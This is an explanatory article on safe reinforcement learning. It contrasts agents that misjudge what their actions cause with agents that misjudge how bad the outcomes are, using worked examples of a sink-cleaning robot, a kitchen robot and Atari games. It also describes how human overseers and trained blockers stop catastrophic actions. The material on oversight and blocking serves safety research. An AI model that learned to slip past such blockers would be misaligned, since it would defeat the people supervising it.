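# Ignorance of dynamics and ignorance of reward as causes of catastrophe in reinforcement learning

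## How a learning agent can cause a disaster

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over time it shifts towards the actions that bring the most total reward. No one tells it which action was right. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots.

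An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. An agent can make one of these because it does not know what its action will lead to, or because it does not know that the result is bad. Here, an agent "knows" something when the estimates stored in its program match the facts. Both kinds of ignorance can cause the same accident, but they may call for different help from people.

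### A robot at the sink

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) opens with the example of a robot that learns to do household chores. Engineers move the robot from simulation to practice environments to real houses, and they step in when it might damage itself, destroy valuable goods or harm someone.

Suppose a robot has to remove limescale from a bathroom sink in which someone has left a pool of bleach. It can rinse the sink before pouring in an acidic descaler, or it can pour the descaler in straight away. If it doesn't rinse first, the acid will react with the bleach and release chlorine, a poisonous gas.

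A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as bleach in the sink, descaler in the gripper and a child in the next room. Rinsing and pouring are *actions*. The *dynamics*, T, give the probability of each next state after an action in a given state, and they include the chemistry of chlorine. The *reward function*, R, specifies how good or bad each state, action or outcome is. Textbooks usually use R for the signal the engineers have programmed. Here, R will usually mean how good or bad things are according to the people the robot serves, because the people in the house matter more than the signal when the question is about disasters.

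The last component is the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore makes quicker solutions worth more. States, actions, T, R and γ together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of such a task.

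A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. A *Q-value* is the same expected total for a state and a particular first action. If the agent acts as well as possible after that first action, its Q-values obey this equation, in which s′ is the next state and a′ the next action:

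Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum covers every state the action might lead to. Each state contributes the reward for reaching it plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action, and this total is weighted by the probability of reaching that state.

Suppose the reward is +10 for a clean sink, 0 for rinsing and −1,000 for poisoning someone. Pouring descaler onto the bleach always cleans the sink, but with probability 0.3 it also releases enough gas to poison the child. With γ at 0.99, rinsing first has a Q-value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, because the clean sink comes one step later. Pouring straight away has a Q-value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1,000) = −290, so a robot with the correct Q-values rinses first.

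A robot that is new to a job does not know the dynamics of its environment (T) or the reward function (R). *Reinforcement Learning* says the field typically assumes that an agent starts without either. The agent can make up for this in two ways.

A *model-free* agent never writes down the dynamics. It adjusts its policy directly, or it keeps a running estimate of each Q-value and corrects the estimate after every experience. In Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this type, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in s′ and then updates:

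Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between what the agent has just experienced and what it had estimated, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. A *model-based* agent instead learns T, and often R too. It uses the learned dynamics, called its *world model*, to predict where a candidate plan would lead before it acts. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe model-free methods as the most widely used class.

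### When one error is too many

Suppose that the robot is model-free and that all its Q-values start at zero, so its estimates for pouring and rinsing are the same. If it pours and the gas reaches the child, it receives a reward of −990. With α at 0.1, its estimate for pouring drops from 0 to −99. The robot now has a reason to rinse first, but only after the gas has reached the child. If the first attempt goes well, as it does seven times out of ten, the estimate rises from 0 to 1 and the robot becomes more likely to pour again.

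Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad experience. For example, a robot that had once mixed bleach with vinegar might generalise and avoid mixing bleach with descaler, but it would already have caused an accident with the vinegar.

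Exploration makes matters worse. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate may never find out that another one is better, so designers commonly have it pick an action at random with a small probability ε. With ε at 0.1 and two actions to choose from, the robot pours without rinsing 5 percent of the time even after its estimates have come to favour rinsing. Over a hundred such sinks, the chance of at least one poisoning is 78 percent. Engineers can reduce ε as training goes on, but most of the random actions then happen early, when the agent knows least. Gammelli and colleagues explain that Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the correct values only if the agent visits every combination of state and action infinitely often, and in this example those combinations include pouring acid on bleach.

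Model-based agents have a better chance of avoiding disaster, in principle. Saunders and colleagues suggest that such an agent could explore safe situations, build a good world model from them, and predict that an action is dangerous without trying it, much as chemists avoid exposure to certain chemicals that no human has ever touched. But this depends on the quality of the model. A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that this search will naturally exploit the model's mistakes. If chlorine is missing from the model, pouring straight away looks like the best plan because it saves a step.

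One proposed remedy is to draw several plausible models from the data and average their predictions. In the sink example, even if only one model in ten contains the chlorine, the average Q-value of pouring falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−290) = −20, and the robot rinses. This works only if at least one model contains the chlorine and the robot's reward function correctly treats a poisoning as a large loss.

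Letting the robot make its mistakes in a simulator helps where the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues judged in 2017 that simulating people accurately was infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its laboratory did not contain.

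The same authors observe that nearly all of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming either that no action has permanent effects or that someone resets the agent to a fresh start after each attempt. The usual measure of performance, *regret*, reflects these assumptions. Regret is the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of some reference policy's, and an algorithm counts as good if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A robot could meet this standard even if it poisoned a child in its first week, provided it cleaned sinks perfectly for ever afterwards.

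### Two definitions of catastrophe

This research has used two main definitions of "catastrophe". Saunders and colleagues define catastrophic actions as those that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They deliberately let the overseer decide which actions qualify. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly but must not hit a pedestrian. Owain Evans, a co-author of both 2017 papers, gives other examples in his slides *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*: breaking laws or moral rules, physically harming people, and manipulating them.

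*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) defines catastrophes as irreparable errors. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Irreparable is a stronger condition than irreversible, since a robot that breaks an egg cannot put it back together but can easily make up for the loss. Catastrophes need not be large in scale, and the earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell includes serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing among them.

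The first definition depends on a person's judgment and the second on whether later conduct can repair the harm, so an action can be catastrophic under either one but not the other. In a version of Pong, one of their test games, Saunders and colleagues declared it a catastrophe for the paddle to go near the bottom of the screen. Ordinary Pong attaches no penalty to that, and the paddle can move up again a moment later. The opposite case is more worrying. An overseer who doesn't know that bleach and acid react will see nothing unacceptable in the robot's reaching for the descaler, so the action is not catastrophic by the first definition, even though the poisoning that follows is irreparable.

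The overseer's definition is easy to apply because it needs only a person who can say no, but it is limited by what that person knows. The irreparability definition doesn't depend on an overseer's knowledge, though someone still has to work out which errors are irreparable. In practice, both definitions treat a catastrophe as an outcome so harmful or irreparable that it must not happen even once, including during learning.

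### One sentence from 2017

Abel and colleagues introduce their experiment on preventing catastrophes by saying that involving a human in the learning process can help prevent disasters that result from "ignorance of the environment's dynamics or of the reward function". They do not develop this distinction before describing a technique for stopping dangerous actions, which they test in a simple video game.

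This is probably because Abel and colleagues wanted methods that work with any learning agent, so they treat the agent as a black box. They concede that a human who does not know what the agent already knows cannot give it the most informative advice. That hardly matters for stopping an action, because the stop works the same way whatever led the agent to try it.

Two robots cleaning a sink could both mix bleach and acid, but for different reasons. The first has never learned that the mixture gives off chlorine, so its transition model T predicts only a clean sink. The second predicts the gas correctly, but its reward function R doesn't penalize poisoning. Both compute a Q-value of 10 for pouring and 9.9 for rinsing, so both pour, and an observer sees the same behavior in each case.

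That person can help in four ways. *Blocking* means a person or a program stops a proposed action before the robot carries it out. A *label* is a person's judgment of a state or stretch of behaviour they have looked at, such as safe or unsafe, better or worse, realistic or unrealistic. A *warning* is a statement, made before the robot acts, about what an action will cause or which outcomes are bad. In a *demonstration*, a person shows what they would do in a given state, such as rinsing the sink first, without having to say why.

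Roboticists use methods similar to these today. One training method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) replaces the robot's own actions with a person's corrections while the robot learns tasks such as charging a phone. Under the study plan *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people with no background in robotics would teach a robot household tasks by demonstration over three visits.

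Human help is not always good. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight experienced robot operators remotely supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled, and their action had a higher Q-value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. Because they were mostly reacting to slow progress, we can infer little from these figures about how reliably a person would spot a danger.

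## Not knowing what an action does and not knowing what is bad

A robot's program holds estimates of the dynamics and the reward function, which researchers write as T̂ and R̂ to distinguish them from the true T and R. The robot "believes" whatever these estimates contain. It is *ignorant of the dynamics* if T̂ gives the wrong probabilities, or none, for what will follow some action. It is *ignorant of the reward* if R̂ gives the wrong value, or none, for how good or bad some outcome is.

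R represents what matters to the people the robot serves, so a robot can learn its programmed signal perfectly and still be ignorant of the reward. For instance, the signal might increase when sinks are clean but not account for poisonous gas.

A robot can also fail to recognise a dangerous situation while knowing which outcomes are bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. It calls such a state irrecoverable, because a collision follows whatever the driver does. An engineer can list the outcomes that are bad in themselves, such as a collision, without knowing any physics, but would have to know the dynamics to list the irrecoverable states. A car at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, so it will hit a pedestrian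 15 metres ahead but can stop for one 30 metres ahead. A self-driving car that gets this distance wrong is ignorant of the dynamics, even if its reward function penalises collisions heavily.

### Uncertainty and confident error

Both kinds of ignorance can be mild or severe. The mild form is uncertainty, where the robot's program holds several estimates and one of them is correct, and the severe form is confident error, where none of them is. For example, a robot with ten models of the sink is uncertain if one of them includes chlorine gas. If none does, the robot is confidently wrong about the gas, even if the models differ on everything else.

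A robot that is uncertain about what its actions do can be cautious. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) have an agent draw many candidate models of its own dynamics and accept only policies that are safe under every one of them. This works if at least one candidate is close to the true dynamics. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of being close enough, 459 draws make it 99 percent likely that at least one is, but if the chance is zero, no number of draws will help. Vignola and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the true dynamics differ from a known starting estimate by no more than a known amount. They acknowledge that nobody could certify any policy as safe without some such assumption. Their guarantee therefore covers uncertainty, but it covers error only up to the size that the engineers allowed for.

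Much the same is true of reward. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from imagined experience, which a learned T̂ generates and a learned R̂ scores. They prove that random reward noise that averages to zero leaves the direction of learning correct on average, and that more trials shrink its effect. More trials don't remove a systematic bias. For example, more ratings will help if the people who rate a robot's work are sometimes too harsh about fumes and sometimes too lenient, but not if none of them knows that chlorine is poisonous.

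When a robot has to act, it often treats a missing estimate as a confident one. The robot whose Q-values all start at zero has no information about the descaler, but it pours exactly as if it were sure that pouring was harmless.

### Facts the robot has not seen

Suppose a robot knows that acid and bleach release chlorine and that chlorine poisons people, but it has not noticed the bleach in the sink. It knows the dynamics and the reward but not the current state. In 2017, Abel and colleagues named only two causes of catastrophe, presumably because they assumed that the agent always observes the full state.

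*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) addresses this third problem. Baumann and Schön train a controller to balance a pendulum while someone else adds weights to the pole or removes them. The weight changes how the pendulum moves, and the controller must infer it from a camera image alone. They also give the example of a self-driving car that must infer from the temperature whether the road is frozen.

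In their system, the program first estimates from the image which weight is on the pole. If the estimate is too uncertain, the program runs a controller that is safe with any of the weights and identifies the weight by matching the resulting motion to recordings from earlier runs. It also stores the result so that it can estimate the weight more accurately from similar images.

An unseen fact resembles ignorance of the dynamics because in both cases the robot wrongly predicts a clean sink and no gas. The remedies differ, because the robot needs to be taught the chemistry only once but has to check every sink for bleach.

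The distinction becomes less clear if the robot cannot check for the hazard. Suppose one sink in five contains bleach that the robot's sensors cannot detect. The best dynamics model it can learn will give every sink a one-in-five chance of containing bleach. That model may be exactly right on average and still be wrong about the sink in front of the robot.

### Rewards that someone has to reveal

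In a textbook reinforcement learning problem, an agent that causes a catastrophe at least learns from the reward how bad it was. But if a person has to provide the reward, the agent may never receive it.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see their reward only some of the time. In one example, a human supervisor gives the rewards and then leaves. The task is the same, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent now receives none. The paper assumes that the agent sees either the true reward or none, which excludes the worse case of a supervisor who gives false rewards.

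If even one reward stays hidden whatever the agent does, the agent may never find the best policy, because it cannot learn to seek or avoid an outcome whose reward it never sees. Practice cannot reveal that reward, but it can still teach the agent the dynamics, since the agent sees the next state after each action whether or not anyone scores it. A household robot that nobody is scoring could eventually learn that pouring descaler on bleach produces a greenish gas and makes people nearby cough, but repeating this would not teach it that coughing is bad.

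Kazemipour and colleagues have their agent treat a reward it has never seen as the worst one possible. In their illustration, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something that is either a snake or a treasure chest, but it never sees which. It learns to avoid going left, but only after trying it often enough to conclude that the reward is hidden. Trying first makes sense where mistakes do little harm. If going left might poison a child, the agent would have to assume the worst before its first attempt.

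### The information test

One way to find out which kind of ignorance caused an accident is to ask what the robot would have done with better information. We can check whether its choice would have changed if it had known the true dynamics but kept its reward estimate, if it had known the true reward but kept its dynamics estimate, and if it had known both. We call this the information test.

Suppose a robot can carry a pan of hot oil across a kitchen by a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 8. On the short route it slips with probability 0.05, and a slip does 1,000 points of harm. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the short route is really worth 10 − 50 = −40 and the robot should go the long way. Four robots with different false beliefs all take the short route:

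| Robot | Believed chance of a slip | Believed harm | Short route, as believed | With the true chance | With the true harm | What changes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | −40 | 10 | only the true dynamics |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −40 | only the true reward |
| C | 0.02 | 50 | 9 | 7.5 | −10 | either one |
| D | 0.001 | 10 | 9.99 | 9.5 | 9 | only both together |

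Robot A knows how bad a spill would be but believes that it never slips. Telling it about burns would be useless, because it multiplies any harm by a probability of zero. Robot B correctly estimates its chance of slipping but sees no harm in a spill, so only learning the true reward would help.

Robot C underestimates both the chance of a slip and the harm, and correcting either estimate is enough to make it prefer the long route. The short route drops to 7.5 points with the true chance of a slip, just below the long route's 8, and to −10 with the true harm.

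Robot D also underestimates both, but by more. If someone tells it the true chance of slipping, its expected harm rises to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the short route still looks better at 9.5. If someone tells it the true harm instead, its expected harm rises to 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and the short route still looks better at 9. An engineer who tried one correction at a time would see no change in the robot's choice and might wrongly conclude that neither error mattered.

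The short route is worth 2 points more than the long one before any harm is counted, so a robot takes the long route only if the chance of a slip times the harm is more than 2. All four results follow from this inequality. A robot that learns the true chance, 0.05, will take the long route if it estimates the harm at more than 40. A robot that learns the true harm, 1,000, will take it if it estimates the chance at more than 0.002. Both of Robot C's estimates are above these thresholds, and neither of Robot D's is.

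Because expected harm is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, there is sometimes no right way to divide the blame between errors in the two. Robot D estimates the expected harm at 0.01 when it is actually 50, so its estimate is 49.99 too low. Correcting the chance alone makes up 0.49 of this shortfall, and correcting the size alone makes up 0.99. Only correcting both makes up the other 48.51, which is 97 percent of the shortfall. Splitting that amount equally between the two errors would be a convention and would not explain anything about the accident.

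Ignorance doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. The sink robot that averaged ten models, only one of which contained chlorine, didn't know the dynamics but still rinsed first.

The test requires an agent whose estimates of T and R an engineer can change separately. A model-free robot has only a Q-value for each route. That value may be too high because the robot is ignorant of T or of R, and the program has nowhere to put a corrected chance of slipping. The test also gives an engineer nothing to correct if a robot took the short route as a random exploratory move, or if an agent has both kinds of knowledge and acts anyway.

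### How far a small error can spread

The kitchen robot makes one choice, but an agent that acts for a long time may repeat the same error at every step. A standard result called the *simulation lemma* bounds how much this can distort the agent's estimates. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in work on efficient exploration, and researchers still use it, for instance in the proofs of *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

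Take a fixed policy and compare its true value with the value that the agent computes from T̂ and R̂. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and Rmax and that R̂ is never off by more than e. Suppose also that T̂ never puts more than a share d of the probability on the wrong next states. Statisticians call d the *total variation distance*, and for Robot A, which believes in a slip chance of 0 when the truth is 0.05, it is 0.05. Then the two values differ by at most

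e/(1 − γ) + γ × d × Rmax/(1 − γ)²

The formula comes from adding up the errors at each step. In one step, the agent gets the immediate reward wrong by at most e. It also assigns a share d of the probability to the wrong next states, which at worst replaces the best possible future, worth Rmax/(1 − γ), with one worth 0. One step therefore adds an error of at most e + γ × d × Rmax/(1 − γ). The agent can make the same errors at every later step, but discounting multiplies them by γ each time, so the total is at most the one-step error times 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

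If γ is 0.99, Rmax is 1, and the reward and dynamics errors are both 1 percent, the reward term is 0.01/0.01 = 1 and the dynamics term is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99. An error in the dynamics seems to be 99 times as harmful as an equal error in the reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reads the lemma this way and concludes that reward error is not severe compared with model error.

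That conclusion goes too far, at least for catastrophes. The total of 100 is uninformative because every policy in this example is worth between 0 and 100, so no two values could differ by more than 100.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains why the formula overshoots. The formula counts another 1 percent of the total probability as misplaced at every step, which adds up to 200 percent after 200 steps. In fact, at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of the probability is still in the right place after 100 steps. The paper derives the smallest bound that always holds, which in this example is 50.25 for both errors together, 49.75 for the dynamics error alone and 1 for the reward error alone.

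The dynamics term is still much larger, but Lobel and Parr's two-state example shows what it takes to reach it. We can picture the example as a machine that either works and earns 1 point per step or is broken and earns nothing. In reality the machine never breaks and is worth 100. The agent's model gives it a 1 percent chance per step of breaking for good, which lowers the estimate to 50.25. The reverse case, in which the machine can break but the model leaves this out, produces the same gap and is more dangerous.

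The loss is large because the machine breaks for good. If a broken machine went back to work after one idle step, the same 1 percent error would lead to a loss of 0.98 points, about as much as a 1 percent error in the reward, instead of 49.75. The lemma therefore shows that small errors about irreparable events can cause very large losses, but not that errors about the dynamics do so in general.

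A 1 percent reward error understates ignorance about a catastrophe. An agent that doesn't know a poisoning is bad has misjudged the worst possible outcome, and its error may span the entire range of rewards. Robot B believes that a spill doesn't reduce its reward, but rewards in its kitchen range from −990 for a trip with a spill to 10 for a trip without one. Its reward error is 100 percent of the range, while Robot A's dynamics error is 5 percent. With a 100 percent reward error, the formula's reward term alone reaches the maximum of 100.

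Timor and colleagues prove a related bound that can instead give reward error the larger multiplier. They measure dynamics error as the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one, and they assume that nearby states have similar rewards and similar futures. With γ at 0.99, the bound multiplies the reward error by 100. Suppose that the policy takes the same action everywhere, that the gap between two nearby states halves at each step, and that the reward changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Then the bound multiplies the dynamics error by only about 20. A hazard with a sharp edge, such as a stairwell, would raise that figure, because a small error in position would change the reward a lot.

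The bound held in all 525 test cases, which used two kinds of simple simulated system. In the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual error, and in the tightest case it was almost exact. A designer can therefore rely on such a bound as an upper limit on the error, but not as an estimate of its size.

Finally, both bounds concern errors in value, and a large error in value may not change what an agent does. Adding 5 points to every reward would raise every estimate in the example by 500 without changing any decision. An agent that picks the best policy in a wrong model may well lose nothing compared with the truly best policy, and Lobel and Parr show that it loses at most twice the value error.

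### What safe-exploration methods take as given

*Safe exploration* is the study of how an agent can avoid doing anything unacceptable while it learns. Its methods differ mainly in whether they assume the agent already knows the dynamics or already knows what is safe.

In early work, the agent often knew the dynamics. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider a rover that knows exactly where each move will take it but doesn't know the safety value of each place, a number that must not fall below a threshold. The rover can measure this value, with some noise, at the places it visits, and it assumes that the value changes gradually. For example, if a place scores at least 5, the threshold is 3 and the value can change by at most 1 per metre, then everywhere within 2 metres is safe. The rover moves to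 a new place only if the place is safe and it can get there and back through safe places.

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) also describes this line of work as exploration with known dynamics and unknown safety functions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to actions with random results, considering robots that may skid on sand or push objects around a pantry. The robot knows the probability of each result but not which one will occur, so it needs a way back to safety that allows for bad luck.

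These robots are ignorant of the reward only in a limited sense. Engineers have already given them the safety threshold, and they can measure the safety value themselves, but they have not surveyed the terrain. Turchetta and colleagues note that their safety value incorporates uncertainty about the environment, so whether a rover is ignorant of the dynamics or of the reward depends partly on how researchers formulate the problem.

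Other researchers assume the opposite and give the agent the safety rule. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) consider a drone that is told which regions to avoid but not how it will respond to its controls. The drone accepts only plans that avoid those regions and end somewhere safe under every model that still fits its data. Among these, it looks for one that should teach it more about its dynamics. It gets the measurement it was after if it ends up where it predicted, and if it drifts off course, the prediction error also improves the model.

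Prajapat and colleagues point out that methods for unknown safety rules usually assume the agent can reach the exact spot it wants to measure. A drone with unknown dynamics cannot do this. An engineer therefore can't simply apply a method built for one kind of ignorance to the other.

Thomas and colleagues also start from a list of unsafe states. Their algorithm applies a penalty C at every step after the agent enters one, and they calculate how large C must be for safe actions always to score higher than unsafe ones. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough when disaster follows within 10 steps of becoming unavoidable. If it can take 500 steps, the penalty must be more than 151. So an engineer who knows exactly what is bad still needs to know something about the dynamics to choose C. In simulated walking and running tasks, the algorithm had far fewer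 safety violations than several model-free methods, but it did not eliminate them.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also treats the dynamics as unknown and requires safety in every training episode. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) assumes that the agent knows both the reward and the cost of unsafe actions, but says its results extend easily to agents that know neither. This is plausible if the agent sees the cost after each action, because it then has only one more number to estimate, but much less so if the cost depends on a person's judgment that the agent may never receive.

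Some methods assume neither kind of knowledge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the agent has to learn both what counts as unsafe and how much of it is acceptable. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, go further and build no model of the dynamics or the reward. Their algorithm, which they tested on a language model, makes small random changes to the policy. People then judge which of two results is more helpful or less harmful, and whether a given result is acceptable at all. As their answers indicate that the policy is nearing a limit, the algorithm pushes it back harder and takes smaller steps.

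This approach requires people to answer a great many questions. In the leading term of the estimate, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of trial runs by 64 and the number of questions by 256. The factor of 64 is the same for an earlier method whose agent could see its rewards directly, so in this analysis not knowing the reward mainly adds work for the people answering questions.

A guarantee of safety throughout training can also be weaker than it appears. Chen and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both limit a policy's average harm. If an accident counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy that causes an accident in one episode out of a hundred meets the requirement. Prajapat and colleagues use a rule that applies at every step, though it holds only with high probability. Their rule is more suitable for catastrophes, because a catastrophe must not happen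 even once.

All of these methods need a safe starting point. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent begins in a safe place. Baumann and Schön's method needs one controller that is safe with every weight, and they suggest that for a mobile robot this could be one that barely moves. Chen and colleagues' method needs a policy that already meets every limit with some margin, such as a language model trained on examples of good answers. Whoever supplies the starting point must know what it will lead to and whether that is acceptable.

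## Blocking the dangerous action

A person who sees a robot about to pour descaler onto bleach can stop it without knowing why it chose to pour. Abel and colleagues call this *action pruning* and illustrate it with a grid in which some squares contain lava. The agent moves one square at a time and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, -200 for entering lava, and 0 for entering any other square.

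Suppose the agent is next to a lava square and chooses to move onto it. A program between the agent and the grid shows the move to a person before it takes effect. The person rejects it, so the agent stays where it is. The program then gives the agent its current square as the next state, along with a reward of −200 or lower. After this, the agent is less likely to try the same move.

The program also stores the rejected move in a table and blocks it automatically from then on. The person can stop watching once the table contains every catastrophic move.

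Blocking works whichever kind of ignorance the agent has, because the person blocking the action supplies both kinds of knowledge. Someone who keeps Robots A, B and D off the short route through the kitchen prevents the spill each time, but has to know both that a robot might slip and that hot oil burns people.

### What the agent learns from a block

Blocking an action gives the agent false information about both the dynamics and the reward. The move actually leads into lava, which carries a penalty of 200, but the agent observes that the move leaves it where it was and that staying there carries the penalty. Abel and colleagues point out that the agent gets no information about whether a person or the environment produced this result.

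The false information still leads to the right choice. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent's square is worth 0.95, because the goal is a few steps away. The agent's Q-value for moving into the lava converges to −200 + 0.99 × 0.95 = −199.06, far below that of any safe move. Without the penalty, it would converge to 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, and the move would appear only to waste a step.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, tried leaving out the penalty for blocked actions. Their agent steers a simulated puck that earns 100 points for reaching a target and loses 100 for entering a forbidden area. They calculated that an agent that learned nothing from being blocked would score about 50 on average, because it would cross the area about a quarter of the time. Their agent did better, but only because the blocking program sometimes let the puck into the area by mistake, and the agent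 then lost the 100 points. Even so, it never settled on the best policy.

A false model can be harmless as long as the blocking continues. Abel and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated taxi. When an agent tried to let a passenger out at the wrong place, a program blocked the action, returned the taxi to its previous state and deducted 0.01 points. One of the agents, R-MAX, builds its own model of the dynamics. That model was wrong about drop-offs, but the agent still solved the task within a few attempts, far faster than without the blocks.

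The false information matters more when the situation changes. A robot that has learned that pouring descaler into this sink does nothing and loses it 1,000 points has not learned about chlorine, so it has no reason to avoid pouring descaler into a bucket of bleach. Even in the grid, an agent that learns about each square and move separately needs a separate block for each side it can enter the lava from. If it knew where the lava was and the penalty for entering it, it could avoid entering from any side.

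### How accurate the helper must be

The person does not need exact Q-values. Suppose they have an estimate for every action, and no estimate is off by more than β. Abel and colleagues propose blocking every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate for the same state.

This rule never blocks the best action. If that action's true value is v, the helper's estimate for it is at least v − β. No other action is truly worth more than v, so no estimate is higher than v + β. The best action's estimate is therefore at most 2β below the highest estimate, and the rule keeps it.

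Every remaining action is at most 4β worse than the best. The highest estimate is at least v − β, so any action the rule keeps has an estimate of at least v − 3β. Its true value is at most β below the estimate, so it is at least v − 4β.

At the sink, rinsing first is worth 9.9 and pouring straight away is worth −290, a difference of 299.9. A helper accurate to within 50 points will always block pouring, because the difference is more than 4 × 50 = 200. A helper accurate to within 80 points may not. If it estimates −70.1 for rinsing and −210 for pouring, the gap is 139.9, less than the 2β = 160 needed to block pouring. Rough estimates are good enough when the catastrophe is much worse than everything else.

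However, the helper has to know how large β is. A helper who has never heard of chlorine will estimate the value of pouring at 10, which is 300 points too high. If this helper also believes that the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, the rule keeps only actions with an estimate of at least 9.98, so it blocks rinsing and lets the robot pour.

Abel and colleagues state that the value of the agent's whole policy is always within 4β of the best policy's value. Their proof shows this only for a single action, and the losses can add up. As with the errors in the simulation lemma, an agent that loses 4β at every step loses 4β/(1 − γ) in total. Suppose an agent can earn either 1 point or 0.6 points at every step, and β is 0.1. The rule may keep both actions, since they differ by exactly 4β. If γ is 0.99 and the agent always takes the worse action, it loses 40 points in total rather than 0.4.

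Small risks can add up in the same way. With β at 0.1, the rule may keep an action that has a 0.04 percent chance of causing 1,000 points of harm, because its expected harm is only 0.4 points. If the agent takes that action a thousand times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 33 percent.

An agent also cannot tell from a Q-value which kind of ignorance is being corrected. The short route through the kitchen is worth −40 because its expected harm is 50, which could come from a 5 percent chance of 1,000 points of harm or a 50 percent chance of 100 points. If a helper gave Robots A and B only the number −40, both would take the long route, but neither could tell whether it had been wrong about slipping or about spills.

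### From a simple game to human overseers

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong. The game has no catastrophes, so they added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. In place of the human, a program read the paddle's speed and blocked every violation.

They averaged the results over 16 trials. After 400,000 actions, an agent without blocking scored nearly as well as the blocked agent, but its total score over the whole period was about five times worse. As Abel and colleagues say, this is unsurprising because the program never let the blocked agent speed. More usefully, they found that the false information from the blocks did not noticeably slow the agent's learning. Since the program detected every violation, the experiment gives no evidence about how well a person would do.

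Later in 2017, Saunders and colleagues used real people. They chose three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching the coyote that chases the player.

Two of the researchers watched each agent for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. They blocked catastrophic actions and penalised the agent for trying them. They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions. They set it to block even doubtful actions, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

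In Pong, the Blocker replaced a dangerous "down" with "up", so when the agent pressed "down" near the bottom of the screen, the paddle went up. This false experience differed slightly from the one in the lava grid.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. That is a large improvement, but it does not meet the standard of zero catastrophes.

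The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen in training. One of these had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped its every attempt to enter.

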